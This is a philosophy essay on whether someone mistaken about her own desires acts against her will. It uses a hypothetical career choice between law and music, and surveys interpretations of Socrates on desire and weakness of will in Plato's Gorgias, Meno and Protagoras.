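# Whether an agent that is mistaken about its own desires acts against its will

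## The question and the distinctions it needs

An agent can be wrong about its own desires and act on the error. Philosophers of action ask whether it then acts against its will. The problem appears in Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, where Socrates claims that a tyrant can do whatever he thinks best and still not do what he wants. The claim sounds odd because each of us seems to be the best available judge of our own desires. *Plato's Gorgias*, a set of course notes on the dialogue, points out that Socrates has to show that a person can think she wants something when she does not, and that it is hard to see who could correct her.

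Suppose Ada is finishing university and could become a lawyer or a musician. She believes she most wants a career in law, but she actually most wants to play music. She regards both as worthwhile work, and since nothing else decides between them, she thinks it best to choose the one she wants more, which she takes to be law. Baker observes in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire* that people facing several acceptable careers often begin by asking what they want, and that it is plausible for them to choose accordingly.

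In case A, Ada's action follows her belief, and she takes a job at a law firm. In case B, it follows her desire. She accepts one engagement after another, lets the application deadlines pass, and three years later earns her living as a cellist, still telling anyone who asks that she wants to be a lawyer. Her friend Bea, unlike Ada, knows that she most wants to play music. Bea also thinks it best to do so, but the firm's offer is in front of her this afternoon, signing is easier than refusing, and she signs.

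| | Believes she most wants | Thinks best | Most wants | Does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, case A | law | law | music | law |
| Ada, case B | law | law | music | music |
| Bea | music | music | music | law |

Bea is the ordinary weak-willed agent. She exhibits akrasia, which is intentionally doing one thing while judging another available action to be better. Ada in case B also acts against her judgment, but that judgment rests on a mistake, and the action gets her what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) retells a similar story, Nomy Arpaly's example of Emily, a doctoral student in chemistry. Emily keeps concluding that she ought to persevere, discounts her growing restlessness each time, and may one day quit because of that restlessness alone. Ada differs from Emily in being wrong about what she wants rather than about what she has reason to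 do, and in case A she does exactly what she thinks best.

The table has separate columns for what an agent thinks best and what the agent wants, which is a philosophical commitment. It fits the view Baker sets out in *The Abductive Case for Humeanism over Quasi-Perceptual Theories of Desire*, that a person can want a thing while thinking it good, thinking it bad, or having no opinion of its value. Anyone who holds that wanting something is the same as thinking it good would have to redraw the table.

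### Four errors

In Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons*, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes petrol for gin, mixes it with tonic and drinks it. Williams thinks it natural to say that the man has no reason to drink it, although he believes that he has, and adds that he nevertheless acts rationally relative to his false belief. The man's error is about a fact, what the liquid is. He really does want gin, and he would put the drink down if he were told it was petrol.

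An error about means is a mistake about what an action will bring about. A patient who wants to be healthy swallows a bitter medicine. It is the medicine named on the label, but it does nothing for her illness. This case is not sharply distinct from the petrol case, since one could also say the drinker chose a bad means of getting gin. George Rudebusch's reading of Socrates, which *Plato's Gorgias* summarises, raises a more serious complication. On that reading, the patient wants the medicine only on condition that it leads to health. If it does not, she never really wanted to drink it and only thought she did. Errors about means would then be errors about one's own desires, and Ada's predicament would be much more common than it looks.

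A miser can avoid both kinds of mistake. He knows what money is and how to get it, he knows that he wants it more than he wants friends, and he gets it. If such a life is poor, he is mistaken about what is good.

Ada might be right about the hours lawyers keep, the way into the profession and the worth of either career, but she is wrong about what she wants. Her error is a mistaken self-ascription, a false belief that one wants something or wants it most. Williams allows for such errors. He ties a person's reasons to what he calls her subjective motivational set, which includes her desires but also her loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation, and he accepts that she may be ignorant of something in the set. But an unknown desire gives her a reason to act only if the action is rationally related to it, so that the action could answer a question she might deliberate about. An unconscious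 wish that surfaces only in symbolic behaviour may explain what she does without giving her any reason to do it. Playing the cello for a living easily meets Williams's condition when the unknown desire is to play music.

Ada's error about her own desires is, in a broad sense, a factual error, like mistaking petrol for gin. But Baker argues that a person's judgment about what she most wants can sometimes help to make itself true, whereas believing that petrol is gin does not change the petrol. If he is right, errors like Ada's should be treated separately.

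### Four meanings of "against her will"

Whether Ada takes the law job "against her will" in case A depends on which of at least four things that phrase means.

Acting against her will may mean doing something that frustrates her desire. In that sense she does act against her will, because she most wants to play music and has just given it up. Bea has given it up too. The standard has to be what a person wants most. Almost every choice leaves some lesser desire unfulfilled, so otherwise nearly everything anyone does would count as acting against their will.

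Someone else might mean that the agent acts against her own judgment. Donald Davidson's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on weakness of will, requires that the agent act intentionally, believe that an alternative is open to her, and judge that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Ada does not meet the third condition in case A, because she judges law to be better and takes it, so in this sense she acts in accordance with her will. Bea meets all three conditions, and so does Ada in case B, provided she accepts her engagements intentionally.

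Aristotle had a stricter notion, which he called *akōn*, usually translated "unwilling" or "involuntary". In the third book of his *Nicomachean Ethics*, he recognises two sources of unwilling action. One is force, as when the wind carries a person off. The other is ignorance of the particular circumstances, as when someone gives a patient a drink to save him and the drink kills him. Nobody forces Ada, but it is harder to say whether she is ignorant in the relevant way. Aristotle's list of particulars includes what one is doing, to whom, with what instrument and to what end. He excludes ignorance of one's own advantage, and he remarks that no sane person could be ignorant of who he is. Not knowing what one most wants is not clearly included or excluded. He also requires that the agent feel pain and regret. If Ada's ignorance did qualify but she never discovered her mistake and stayed contentedly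 at the firm, Aristotle would call her action "not voluntary", which he distinguishes from unwilling.

The remaining meaning comes from Harry Frankfurt's work on desires about desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) describes an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving. When the craving wins, he can say with some justice that he took the drug against his will, because he disowns the desire that moved him. In case A, Ada approves of whatever moves her to sign, so she does not act against her will in this sense. In case B, her desire for music moves her, and if somebody pointed it out, she might well reject it as a distraction from her real ambition. On this account, she may be acting against her will in case B, even though she ends up with what she most wants.

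### What moves her and what would satisfy her

Like "will", the word "want" has more than one sense. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes two. In the behavioural sense, a person wants something if she is disposed to act to get it. In the other sense, she wants something if she is genuinely attracted to it, meaning that it appeals to her and she views the prospect with pleasure. Roughly, the first sense covers what moves an agent and the second covers what she would find satisfying.

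Heathwood takes his opening illustration from Justin Gosling. After a morning's work, a man badly wants to go for a walk, but a note arrives from a deeply depressed acquaintance, and he reluctantly goes to keep him company. He later says that he did not want to make the visit at all. A critic replies that he was free to take his walk, so he must have wanted the visit more. Both remarks sound true, and both can be true if they use "want" in different senses. Derek Parfit argues for the same distinction more briefly. When two friends are planning a day together, one of them can say without contradicting himself that he does not want them to do what he wants to do.

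Which rows of the table are correct depends on which of these senses is used. In Heathwood's behavioural sense, whatever a person voluntarily does is what she most wanted to do among her options. Ada in case A therefore most wanted law and was not mistaken about it. Bea's row is also incorrect in this sense, because her signing shows that she most wanted to sign. Only case B is still correct, since Ada is wrong about a desire that everyone else can see from her conduct. In the attraction sense, all three rows are correct.

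Desire can also be tied to action more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) defends the action-based theory with the example of Janet, who craves a mango but cannot face going to the shop. She is disposed to get one even though she is not trying to. On this view, one desire is stronger than another if the agent would act on it when the two conflict and all else is equal. All else may not be equal for Ada on the day she signs. She could have a real disposition to choose music, but a false belief about herself prevents her from acting on it.

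Philosophers usually count a desire as satisfied when the desired state of affairs comes about, whatever the person then feels. Even that state can be hard to specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether Nora, who wants tea, must drink it or only have a cup, and how soon. Nora could also fairly complain if the tea contained arsenic. The blog post *Theorizing about desire* (2008) raises a similar difficulty about someone who mistakes a plastic apple for a real one and feels tempted to eat it. Intuitively he desires to eat it, but he does not if a theory of desire is supposed to identify what it would be good for him to get.

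Perhaps neither sense alone captures what Ada means when she asks what she most wants. Baker compares two people who would be equally happy to find their offices clean, only one of whom is willing to do any cleaning. He thinks the willing one obviously wants it more, so motivation contributes to the strength of a desire. But he finds no common scale for adding motivation to intensity of feeling, and he concludes that the strengths of our desires are often indeterminate. Ada's question has a definite answer by stipulation, but the same question may not have one for real people choosing careers.

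### Why would she choose law?

Even with that stipulation, case A is puzzling. A belief is supposed to fit the world and is false if it doesn't, whereas a desire sets a target for the world to fit and isn't false just because it is unfulfilled. Ada's conviction that she most wants law is a belief about her desires, and it is false because it misdescribes them.

According to the Humean theory of motivation, action requires a desire. Sinhababu, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, adds that action requires no mental states beyond a desire and a belief about how to fulfil it. Davidson adds that someone who wants to do one thing more than another, and believes herself free to do either, will do the first if she intentionally does either. Together with the description of Ada, these principles predict that she becomes a musician, but in case A she goes to the law firm.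 If she wants music more, what moves her to choose law? A false belief about a desire is not the desire itself, and it is unclear how it could motivate her as the desire would. Perhaps another desire, guided by the belief, moves her, or perhaps the description of Ada is incoherent. Which answer is right depends on whether, and how, a person can be mistaken about her own desires.

Decision theory lets us state the puzzle numerically. A utility function assigns each outcome a number representing how strongly the agent prefers it, and a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs 2014) defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act will lead to it. According to the theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

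Suppose Ada has a credence of 0.9 that she would settle at the firm and 0.1 that she would soon leave, and thinks a musical career is as likely to succeed as to fail. The utilities below are invented, with an arbitrary zero point and unit.

| Outcome | Credence, given the choice | Actual utility | Utility she believes she assigns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Settles at the firm | 0.9 | 40 | 80 |
| Soon leaves the firm | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
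| Succeeds in music | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Fails in music | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |

With her actual utilities, law has an expected utility of 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 0 = 36 and music has 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55. With the utilities she believes she has, law has 72 and music has 30. Her arithmetic is correct and her credences are the same in both calculations, but the first favors music and the second favors law.

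Which column gives Ada's utilities depends on what utility measures. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* describes utility as the degree to which an outcome would satisfy the agent's desires. On that reading, Ada takes the worse option in case A, judged by her own desires. An economist who infers preferences from choices would see her sign with the firm and conclude that, given her credences, law had the higher expected utility for her all along.

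## Socrates on doing what one thinks best without doing what one wants

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Polus, a young follower of the orator Gorgias, tells Socrates that good orators have the greatest power in their cities because, like tyrants, they put to death anyone they wish, and confiscate property and banish people as they think fit. Socrates replies that Polus has confused doing what one thinks best with doing what one wants. Orators and tyrants do whatever they think best, he says, but they do almost nothing they want, and so they have less power than anyone else in the city. The Greek verb for wanting in this passage is *boulesthai*, and scholars disagree about whether Socrates uses it for desire in general or only for one special kind.

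Polus sees no difference between the two descriptions, so Socrates first shows him that he needs one. Brown and Shaw, in *Socrates and Coherent Desire*, find four claims in the exchange that cannot all be true:

- (a) To have power is to be able to do what one wants.
- (b) Doing what one wants and doing what one thinks best are the same thing.
- (c) An agent who lacks intelligence harms himself by doing what he thinks best.
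- (d) Power benefits the person who has it.

It follows from (a) and (b) that power is the ability to do what one thinks best. A fool can have that ability, and by (c) he harms himself when he uses it, which contradicts (d). Polus and Gorgias admire the power of orators because they think it enables a person to live well, so saying that power is usually good and only occasionally harmful would not resolve the conflict. Brown and Shaw point out that, to contradict such a strong claim, (c) need only mean that nobody comes to live well by doing what he thinks best without intelligence. Another worry is that Socrates denies in other dialogues that power is always a fine thing. Wolfsdorf (2008) answers in *Gorgias 466a4–468e5* that (d) is not a theory of power in general. Socrates asks Polus whether, in calling orators powerful, he means that they have something good for them, and Polus says that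 of course he does.

Polus could still escape by insisting that orators are intelligent. Socrates, who argued earlier that rhetoric is a knack for pleasing audiences and not an expertise, invites him to do so. Polus does not, and Socrates goes on to argue against (b).

A little later Socrates gives Polus a cruder example of doing as one thinks fit. Suppose Socrates hides a dagger under his arm in a crowded market and boasts that anyone he picks will die on the spot. If that were great power, everybody would have it, since anybody could set fire to the Athenian arsenals. Polus agrees that it is not great power, because the man with the dagger will certainly suffer for it. So Polus too thinks that doing as one sees fit is worth having only if it turns out well.

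### The argument at 467c–468e

The argument against (b) runs as follows, with the standard page references to Plato's text.

1. Someone who does one thing for the sake of another wants the other thing, and not the thing he does (467c–e).
2. Everything is good, bad, or intermediate, meaning neither good nor bad (467e–468a).
3. People do intermediate things for the sake of good things (468a–b).
4. So people do not want to kill, banish or confiscate just as such. They want to do these things if they are beneficial, and do not want to if they are harmful (468c).
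5. A tyrant may kill someone because he thinks it better for himself, when it is really worse (468d).
6. That tyrant does what he thinks best, but he does not do what he wants (468d–e).

Socrates supports step 1 with the examples of a patient who swallows a painful medicine for the sake of health and a merchant who risks a sea voyage for the sake of wealth. He says nobody wants the danger and trouble of the voyage. He counts wisdom, health, wealth and the like as good things. Intermediate things, which are sometimes good, sometimes bad and sometimes neither, include sitting, walking, running and sailing, as well as sticks and stones. At step 3 he adds killing and banishing to the intermediate things, because even a tyrant kills in the belief that he will be better off for it.

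Steps 1 and 4 conflict as stated, because according to step 1 the patient does not want to take the medicine at all, and according to step 4 he wants to take it if it will help him. Wolfsdorf resolves this by distinguishing wanting something as an end from wanting it as a means. The patient wants health as an end and the medicine only as a means, and step 1 is a blunt first statement of this. Brown and Shaw add that an end need not be a separate product of the action. For example, someone may return borrowed weapons to help a friend, and returning them may itself be the act that helps him. Returning weapons still counts as intermediate under that description, because it is sometimes bad.

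Wealth and health are awkward examples of good things, because Socrates argues elsewhere that they harm people who use them foolishly. Brown and Shaw think he lists them here because Polus will accept them. On Socrates' considered view, wealth is intermediate, and the merchant must ultimately be seeking something that never harms anyone. If wealth were good without qualification, tyrants would often do what they want, because clever people often get the wealth they seek.

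Even if every step is sound, the conclusion is only that a tyrant *may* fail to do what he wants. Barney, in *Plato on the Desire for the Good*, stresses that it remains conditional until Socrates has shown that a tyrant's acts are bad for him. Polus offers Archelaus, who had recently seized the throne of Macedonia, as a test case. Archelaus got his uncle and cousin drunk, drove them off by night and murdered them. He then threw his seven-year-old brother down a well and told the boy's mother that the boy had fallen in while chasing a goose. Polus thinks Archelaus is obviously happy. Socrates goes on to argue that injustice is the worst thing that can happen to the person who commits it, and the conclusion that Archelaus does not do what he wants follows only with that addition.

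By 509e, Callicles has taken over from Polus, and Socrates asks him whether not wishing to do wrong is enough to keep a person from doing it, or whether the person also needs some power or art. Socrates recalls having agreed with Polus that "all who do wrong do it against their will" (*akōn*, unwilling), in W. R. M. Lamb's translation (*Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 3*, 1925). Barney points out that the recollection is inaccurate, since nobody had mentioned willing or unwilling action in the argument with Polus. Socrates assumes that whatever a person does without wanting to, he does unwillingly.

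### Who desires bad things?

Socrates argues for a similar conclusion in Plato's *Meno* (77b–78b, available in English at the Perseus online library). Meno defines virtue as desiring fine things and being able to get them. Socrates gets him to replace "fine" with "good" and then objects that the first half of the definition adds nothing, because everyone desires good things. Meno replies that some people desire bad things. Socrates divides these people into groups and argues, one group at a time, that none of them does.

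| People said to desire bad things | What they believe | How Socrates eliminates them |
|---|---|---|
| The mistaken | The bad things are good | What they desire is really good things |
| The base | The things are bad, but will benefit them | Nobody who thinks a thing beneficial knows that it is bad, so they join the mistaken |
| The masochists | The things are bad and will harm them | They would have to want to be miserable, and nobody wants that |

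"The base" and "the masochists" are Wolfsdorf's (2006) labels, from *Desire for Good in Meno 77B2-78B6*. On his account, Meno believes the base exist because he probably has in mind people who expect to profit from what they pursue, though they recognise that the best sort of person would look down on it. These people recognise that others consider it bad. Once Socrates makes clear that he means *knowing* it to be bad, and so harmful, Meno stops believing that the base exist.

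The masochists are harder to dismiss. Socrates assumes that anyone who wants the cause of misery also wants misery. Barney observes that this sounds more like advice to a rational person than a description of people. A man can want a drink that he knows will make him miserable without wanting to be miserable. Her defence is that, for Plato, a desire need only come from seeing something valuable in its object, such as pleasure or honour, and not from any thought about one's long-term happiness.

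Socrates says that people who mistakenly desire bad things are "really desiring the good", since they think those things good. Barney finds no argument for this step. Oedipus wanted to marry Queen Jocasta, who was his mother, but he did not want to marry his mother. If we may describe a desire only in words the agent would accept, Oedipus never wanted to marry his mother. In some conversations, though, it would be both true and informative to say that he did.

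### The Appearance thesis and the Reality thesis

Both dialogues seem to contain two claims about desire. Barney calls them the Appearance thesis, that everyone desires what seems good to them, and the Reality thesis, that everyone desires only what is in fact good for them.

The Appearance thesis and the Reality thesis differ when someone is mistaken about what is good, though they can look like the same claim. If a woman says she wants an apple, we take her to want a real apple, not something that merely looks like one. Likewise, someone who pursues wealth because it seems good to him thinks it really is good and wants it for that reason. Now suppose that power without wisdom is not good, and that Archelaus, who lacks wisdom, says he wants to be the most powerful man in Macedonia. By the Appearance thesis he wants this power, because it seems good to him. By the Reality thesis he does not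 want it, because it is not good. The Reality thesis therefore seems to rule out desiring the wrong things by mistake, which the Appearance thesis allows.

Barney illustrates the difficulty with an example from Gerasimos Santas. A man at dinner wants pepper and reaches for a shaker that contains salt. Santas calls pepper the intended object of his action, because it fits the description the man would give of what he is after. The salt is the actual object, the thing we see him going for. Someone across the table could correctly say, "You don't really want that!" Barney thinks the tyrant makes the same kind of mistake, though his is much larger and he will resist correction far more stubbornly. His intended object is something good for him, and his actual object is a murder that will ruin him.

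The example does not settle whether the diner wants the salt. In a way he does, since he is reaching for that particular shaker. Gregory Vlastos, whom Barney quotes, thought Socrates should have said the same about tyrants: they do desire the assassinations they carry out, under the false description "good". But Vlastos adds that the doctrine that all wrongdoing is involuntary would then no longer hold.

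### Does Socrates slide from one to the other?

Critics have long suspected that Socrates uses a trick to get from the Appearance thesis to the Reality thesis, and Barney thinks it most likely occurs at step 4. Archelaus could readily accept that if killing his rivals does him no good, he does not want to kill them, meaning that he will drop the plan if he comes to think it useless. Socrates needs the sentence to mean that if the killings will in fact do Archelaus no good, he does not want them now, even while he is giving the order. Polus seems uneasy at this point, and Socrates twice has to ask him why he does not answer.

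The claim that Archelaus wants to kill his rivals if it benefits him is ambiguous. The condition may be part of what he wants, which is to kill-his-rivals-if-it-benefits-him. Or it may be a condition on his having the desire, so that he wants to kill them if and only if doing so benefits him. The first reading is plausible, but it does not imply the second. Not wanting to do something is also different from wanting not to do it. Barney credits Sergio Tenenbaum with the point that Socrates is entitled at most to say that Archelaus wants *not* to do what will not benefit him. Archelaus could want that and still want to kill his rivals under some other description.

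Chafets (2021), in *The Good and Its Guises*, defends Socrates by making the condition part of the desire, so that whenever we act on a desire, we want its object provided that the object is good. Archelaus then has a real desire, to kill his rivals provided that it is good to do so. When he kills them and it is not good, he has not done what he wanted. This yields step 6 without any slide, but perhaps less than Socrates needs. A woman who wants an umbrella provided that it rains is not disappointed if the day stays dry. To show that Archelaus is frustrated, Socrates must also credit him with an unconditional desire, presumably to live well.

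If Socrates does mean the Reality thesis literally, he faces another problem, which Barney emphasizes. He must explain why Archelaus kills his rivals if Archelaus does not want to kill them. Archelaus's belief that killing them is best would have to do everything a desire does, including moving him to act, without being a desire. Ada's choice of law in case A raised the same puzzle.

### Readings that limit what Socrates accepts

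Perhaps Socrates does not believe the argument. Kevin McTighe, whose 1984 paper Wolfsdorf discusses at length, holds that Socrates aims it only at Polus, to shake his confidence in his own wisdom. McTighe's best evidence is the list of good things, which includes health and wealth. Ordinary people value these, but Socrates does not think them good without qualification. So when he says that people want good things, he can only mean that they want what they value as good. But at step 6 he needs them to want what is really good. On McTighe's view the argument is fallacious, but this does not matter because Socrates is not stating a theory of desire. A difficulty for this reading is that Socrates refers back to the argument with approval at 509e, long after Polus has dropped out of the conversation. Wolfsdorf also replies that Socrates and Polus offer the list as a list of what is good, not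 of what people merely think good.

On Wolfsdorf's own reading, Socrates borrows a premise from common opinion, that wisdom, health and wealth are good and that people generally act to get them, because arguing for his own view of the good would take too long at this stage. Socrates treats these things as really good throughout, so he never shifts from the apparent good to the real good. Step 6 then contrasts carrying out the means one thinks best with achieving the end one wants. A tyrant who confiscates an estate to get rich, but provokes a revolt that ruins him, has done only the first. *Power, Getting What You Want, and Happiness* likewise defends the argument as valid with "power" and "want" in their conventional senses.

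This reading is the easiest to believe, and it makes Socrates' claim much less shocking than Polus finds it. On the borrowed premise alone, a tyrant who confiscates an estate and gets rich may have done what he wanted. Socrates needs the later arguments about injustice to support his claim that tyrants do almost nothing they want.

### Readings that give wanting a special sense

Heda Segvic thinks Socrates introduces a notion of wanting that resembles perceiving. A person perceives a tree only if her image of it comes from the tree in the right way. Similarly, as Wolfsdorf quotes her, a person wants to do something in this sense only if her wanting it is linked to her recognising that it is good. It is not enough that she believes it is good and is right by coincidence. Segvic admits that people don't ordinarily use the word this way, but she thinks they need this notion and sometimes grope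 for it. It explains why Socrates cares so much about whether orators have intelligence, since without it they could not recognise what is good.

Wolfsdorf objects that Socrates never hints at an extraordinary sense of "want". According to Barney, Segvic concedes that on her reading Polus agrees to the steps only because he misunderstands them. Her reading also makes wanting so demanding that most people, who have only shaky opinions about what is good, would want very little.

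According to Barney, Rachana Kamtekar distinguishes two kinds of desire. Everyone has ordinary desires, for which the *Meno* often uses the verb *epithumein*, and vicious people have them for bad things as well as good ones. *Boulesthai* refers to an underlying orientation towards the good, which people may not avow but which shows in other ways, such as whether they are satisfied when they get what they were after. Kamtekar can cite an odd remark near the end of the *Meno* argument, where Socrates asks what being miserable is except desiring bad things and getting them. On that definition, if nobody desired bad things in any sense, nobody could be miserable. But Socrates changes verbs in the middle of the argument, so if the verbs refer to different states, he has refuted Meno by a deliberate fallacy. Barney thinks it more likely that Socrates uses them interchangeably, as Plato often does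 when he writes about desire for the good.

Brown and Shaw begin from the peculiar way Socrates attributes beliefs to Polus. When Polus asks whether doing what one thinks best is a great power, Socrates answers that Polus himself says it is not. Polus protests that he says it is. Socrates means that Polus already holds other, deeper beliefs that imply it is not. We do much the same when a friend scorns a colleague he has cherished for years and we tell him that he doesn't really think that.

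Brown and Shaw extend this to desires. A person wants something, in the sense of *boulesthai*, if it would seem best to her once she had reasoned all her present attitudes into coherence. Everyone, when asked, says that she unconditionally wants to live well. Socrates argues Polus into admitting that doing injustice is worse than suffering it, and he expects the same result with anybody. So tyrants, like everyone else, want to act justly, and they do least of what they want because they are most able to commit injustice and escape punishment. On this reading, Socrates starts from the agent's own point of view and still arrives at what is really good for the agent. His confidence is inductive, since he has always found that people share beliefs and desires that favour justice. Brown and Shaw grant that further examinations could prove him wrong by revealing a perfectly coherent tyrant. They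 count this openness to refutation as a strength because it answers the worry that talk of hidden wants is an excuse for dictating to people.

### Readings on which desire aims at the real good

Terry Penner thinks that the Reality thesis is literally true of ordinary desire. His best argument, in a passage that Wolfsdorf quotes, is that parents want what is best for their children, which is different from wanting what they *think* is best. He says that only an exceptionally obtuse parent would assume that the two always coincide. A person may likewise want for herself whatever is really best for her. Penner also holds that what counts as a particular action depends on its consequences. Wolfsdorf gives the example of John, who would in fact be happy if he married an heiress and who wrongly believes that Mary is one. On Penner's view, John does not want to marry Mary, because marriage to her,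 with all its consequences, is not the marriage he wants.

Barney describes a related version, found in Penner's work with Christopher Rowe, in which everything a person does comes from a single standing desire for the good, whatever the good turns out to be. This explains why a tyrant kills his rivals, since he has that desire and believes that killing them will satisfy it. But it also implies that nobody desires anything more specific, which Barney finds hard to accept. Some desires do have the form Penner needs, such as wanting to eat at the best restaurant in Chinatown, whichever that is, but we notice them because most of our desires are not like that.

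Brown and Shaw raise a different problem for Penner. If what a person wants depends on how things really are, then perhaps what he thinks best does too. Tyrants would then fail to do even what they think best, but Socrates insists that they succeed. If what a person thinks best depends only on how things look to him, Penner has to explain why what a person wants does not.

Callard (2017) holds in *Everyone Desires the Good* that one need not choose between the theses. She proposes that a person desires a thing only if it both is good and seems good to them, and that even then they may not desire it. People therefore desire only some of the things they think they desire, and only some of the things that are good. Telling them so gives them a reason to find out which of their supposed desires are mistaken and which goods they have overlooked. This would explain why Socrates repeats so often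 that everyone desires the good, since he says it to start them inquiring. But Callard's proposal, like any literal Reality thesis, must explain what moves Archelaus to pursue something that seems good to him but is not, if he does not desire it.

Barney keeps the Appearance thesis but makes the Reality thesis more modest. In her view, it only clarifies what people are trying to do when they desire something. Plato holds that people desire a thing because they already take it to be good, and they can be wrong about that, whereas Thomas Hobbes held that people call a thing good because they desire it. Barney's best evidence is a passage in the *Republic* where Socrates says that many people are content with what merely passes for justice, but nobody is content with what merely passes for good. On this reading, Archelaus has the murderous desires he says he has, but he fails at what he was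 trying to do in having them.

Barney acknowledges that on this reading Archelaus does what he wants in a perfectly good sense, so Socrates should not say without qualification that Archelaus acts unwillingly. She suggests that Plato has a looser notion of unwilling action than Aristotle does. Plato's wrongdoer acts unwillingly in that "he does not want as he wants to want", but he is still responsible and will face punishment in the afterlife.

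### Ada and the tyrant

Unlike Archelaus, who is wrong about the good, Ada in case A is wrong about her own desires. We can make her case more like his by supposing that the law job will be bad for her and that music would have been good for her.

| Reading | Is Archelaus also wrong about his own desires? | Does Ada do what she wants when she takes the law job? |
|---|---|---|
| McTighe | The argument is no evidence either way | The argument is no evidence either way |
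| Wolfsdorf | No, only about what his actions will achieve | Not if the job fails to bring her the end she took it for |
| Segvic | Yes | No, because she cannot recognise a goodness that the job lacks |
| Kamtekar | Yes, about his underlying orientation, though he does desire bad things | Not in the sense of *boulesthai*, though she may have an ordinary desire for it |
| Brown and Shaw | Yes | No, if her attitudes, made coherent, would favour music |
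| Penner | Yes, about which actions he wants | No |
| Callard | Yes | No, because the job only seems good |
| Barney | Not about the desires he acts on | In a sense she does, but she misses the good she was aiming at |

On five of these readings, someone who is mistaken about the good is also mistaken about what he wants. Archelaus believes that he wants to kill his rivals, but he does not want to. His mistake is not quite like Ada's on any of the five. Archelaus would discover what he wants by learning what is good for him, whereas Ada could learn everything about law and music and still not know which she wants more.

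The difference is clear if both careers would be equally good for Ada, which the original story allows. Penner would then have no reason to deny that she wants the law job, and neither would Callard or Segvic, provided she sees the good in it. Yet she has given up what she most wants. She is mistaken about which of two desires is stronger, and Barney observes that most of Plato's texts on desire for the good do not compare desires.

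Wolfsdorf's reading handles this case better. Ada's goal in choosing a career is to do what she most wants, and taking the law job is a bad way to achieve it, so her mistake about her own desires is in effect a mistake about means. Like the patient who swallows a useless medicine, she does what she thinks best without doing what she wants, even if the law is an excellent career for her.

Brown and Shaw's reading also applies to Ada without assuming that law is bad. Someone could question her as Socrates questions Polus, asking which evenings of the past year she would gladly live again and why she keeps putting off the application. If her answers as a whole favoured music, she would have her own reasons to give up the belief that she wants law. But their Socrates would count a career in music among the intermediate things, along with sailing and wealth, because it can go badly for the person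 who has it. Strictly speaking, Ada wants to live well, and she wants to play the cello only if that is a way of living well.

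## Socrates and Aristotle on whether anyone knowingly does the worse thing

Archelaus and Ada both do what they think best, and if they fail to get what they want, it is because they are mistaken. Bea seems to fail without being mistaken about anything. She knows that she most wants to play music and thinks it best to do so, but she signs with the law firm because signing is easier. In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates argues that no one ever acts against what they think best.

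Socrates is talking to Protagoras, the most famous of the sophists, who taught young men for a fee how to live well. Most people, Socrates says, believe that a man can have knowledge and still be governed by anger, pleasure, pain, love or fear, which drag his knowledge about like a slave. Socrates thinks they are wrong. Protagoras agrees, and adds that he of all men would be ashamed to think otherwise. But the crowd can reply that many people know what is best, are able to do it, and do something else because pleasure overcomes them. Socrates therefore sets out to explain to the crowd what happens to these people, if they are not overcome by pleasure.

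### The argument against being overcome

He begins by getting the crowd, for whom Protagoras answers, to accept that pleasure is the only good. Why do they call some enjoyments of food, drink and sex bad? They cannot object to the enjoyment itself, only to the disease and poverty that follow, and these are painful. They call exercise, military service and cautery good, although all three hurt, because these lead to health, safety and wealth, which bring pleasure or relieve pain. Socrates invites them several times to name some other standard by which they call a pleasure bad or a pain good, and they have none to offer. "Good" and "pleasant" are then two names for one thing, as are "bad" and "painful", and he may exchange them:

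- A man does what is bad, knowing that it is bad, because pleasure overcomes him.
- A man does what is bad, knowing that it is bad, because the good overcomes him.

Socrates imagines a rude questioner who laughs at the second sentence and asks whether the good was worth the bad. It was not, or the man would have made no mistake. But a good can fail to be worth a bad only by being smaller or fewer, so "being overcome" means taking a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good. Wolfsdorf (2006), in *The Ridiculousness of Being Overcome by Pleasure*, finds a second reduction to absurdity in the next lines, where Socrates puts "pleasant" and "painful" back in. The man now knowingly takes more pain for less pleasure. To the possible objection that a pleasure today is very different from a pain next year, Socrates answers that they can differ only in pleasure and pain, so one should weigh everything,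 near and remote alike, and do whatever is more pleasant overall.

Pasnau (2021), in *Where Socratic Akrasia Meets the Platonic Good*, doubts that Socrates derives a strict contradiction. That would require the premise that people always choose what they judge to be better or more pleasant, which begs the question against the crowd. Pasnau thinks the absurdity Socrates finds in weakness of will is psychological. If a nurse offered a blood donor two needles that work equally well, one almost painless and the other rather painful, we could not understand a donor who chose the painful one without some bizarre explanation. If every choice is only between amounts of pleasure and pain, the weak-willed man is as unintelligible as that donor, not merely foolish.

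### Why near pleasures win

Socrates still has to explain what happens when someone seems to knowingly do the worse thing. He says that objects look larger, and equally strong sounds seem louder, when they are near. If our welfare depended on choosing large things, we would need an art of measurement to protect us from the power of appearance, which makes us change our minds and regret our choices. He concludes that because our welfare depends on choosing pleasures and pains correctly, we need an art that measures those.

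Suppose that an evening's drinking would give a man 6 units of pleasure that night and 10 units of pain the next day, and that anything not immediate looks half its size. The numbers and the halving rule are invented.

| When he considers it | Apparent pleasure | Apparent pain | Apparent balance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A week before | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| With the drink in front of him | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| The next day | 3 | 10 | −7 |
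| True values | 6 | 10 | −4 |

When the drinker drinks, he seems to gain 1 but loses 4. He was right a week earlier to think it a mistake, and he is right again the next day. He can therefore say sincerely that he knew better, even though he did not think abstaining was better when he drank. Singpurwalla (2006), in *Reasoning with the Irrational*, reconstructs Socrates' account as the same sequence of correct belief, loss of belief and regret. The art of measurement cures the drinker by having him double the apparent size of whatever is distant, so that he gets −4 from any standpoint. In the *Protagoras*, Socrates concludes that being overcome by pleasure is ignorance, by which he means false opinion about important matters. He tells the crowd that they fare badly because they will not pay the sophists, who claim to cure this ignorance.

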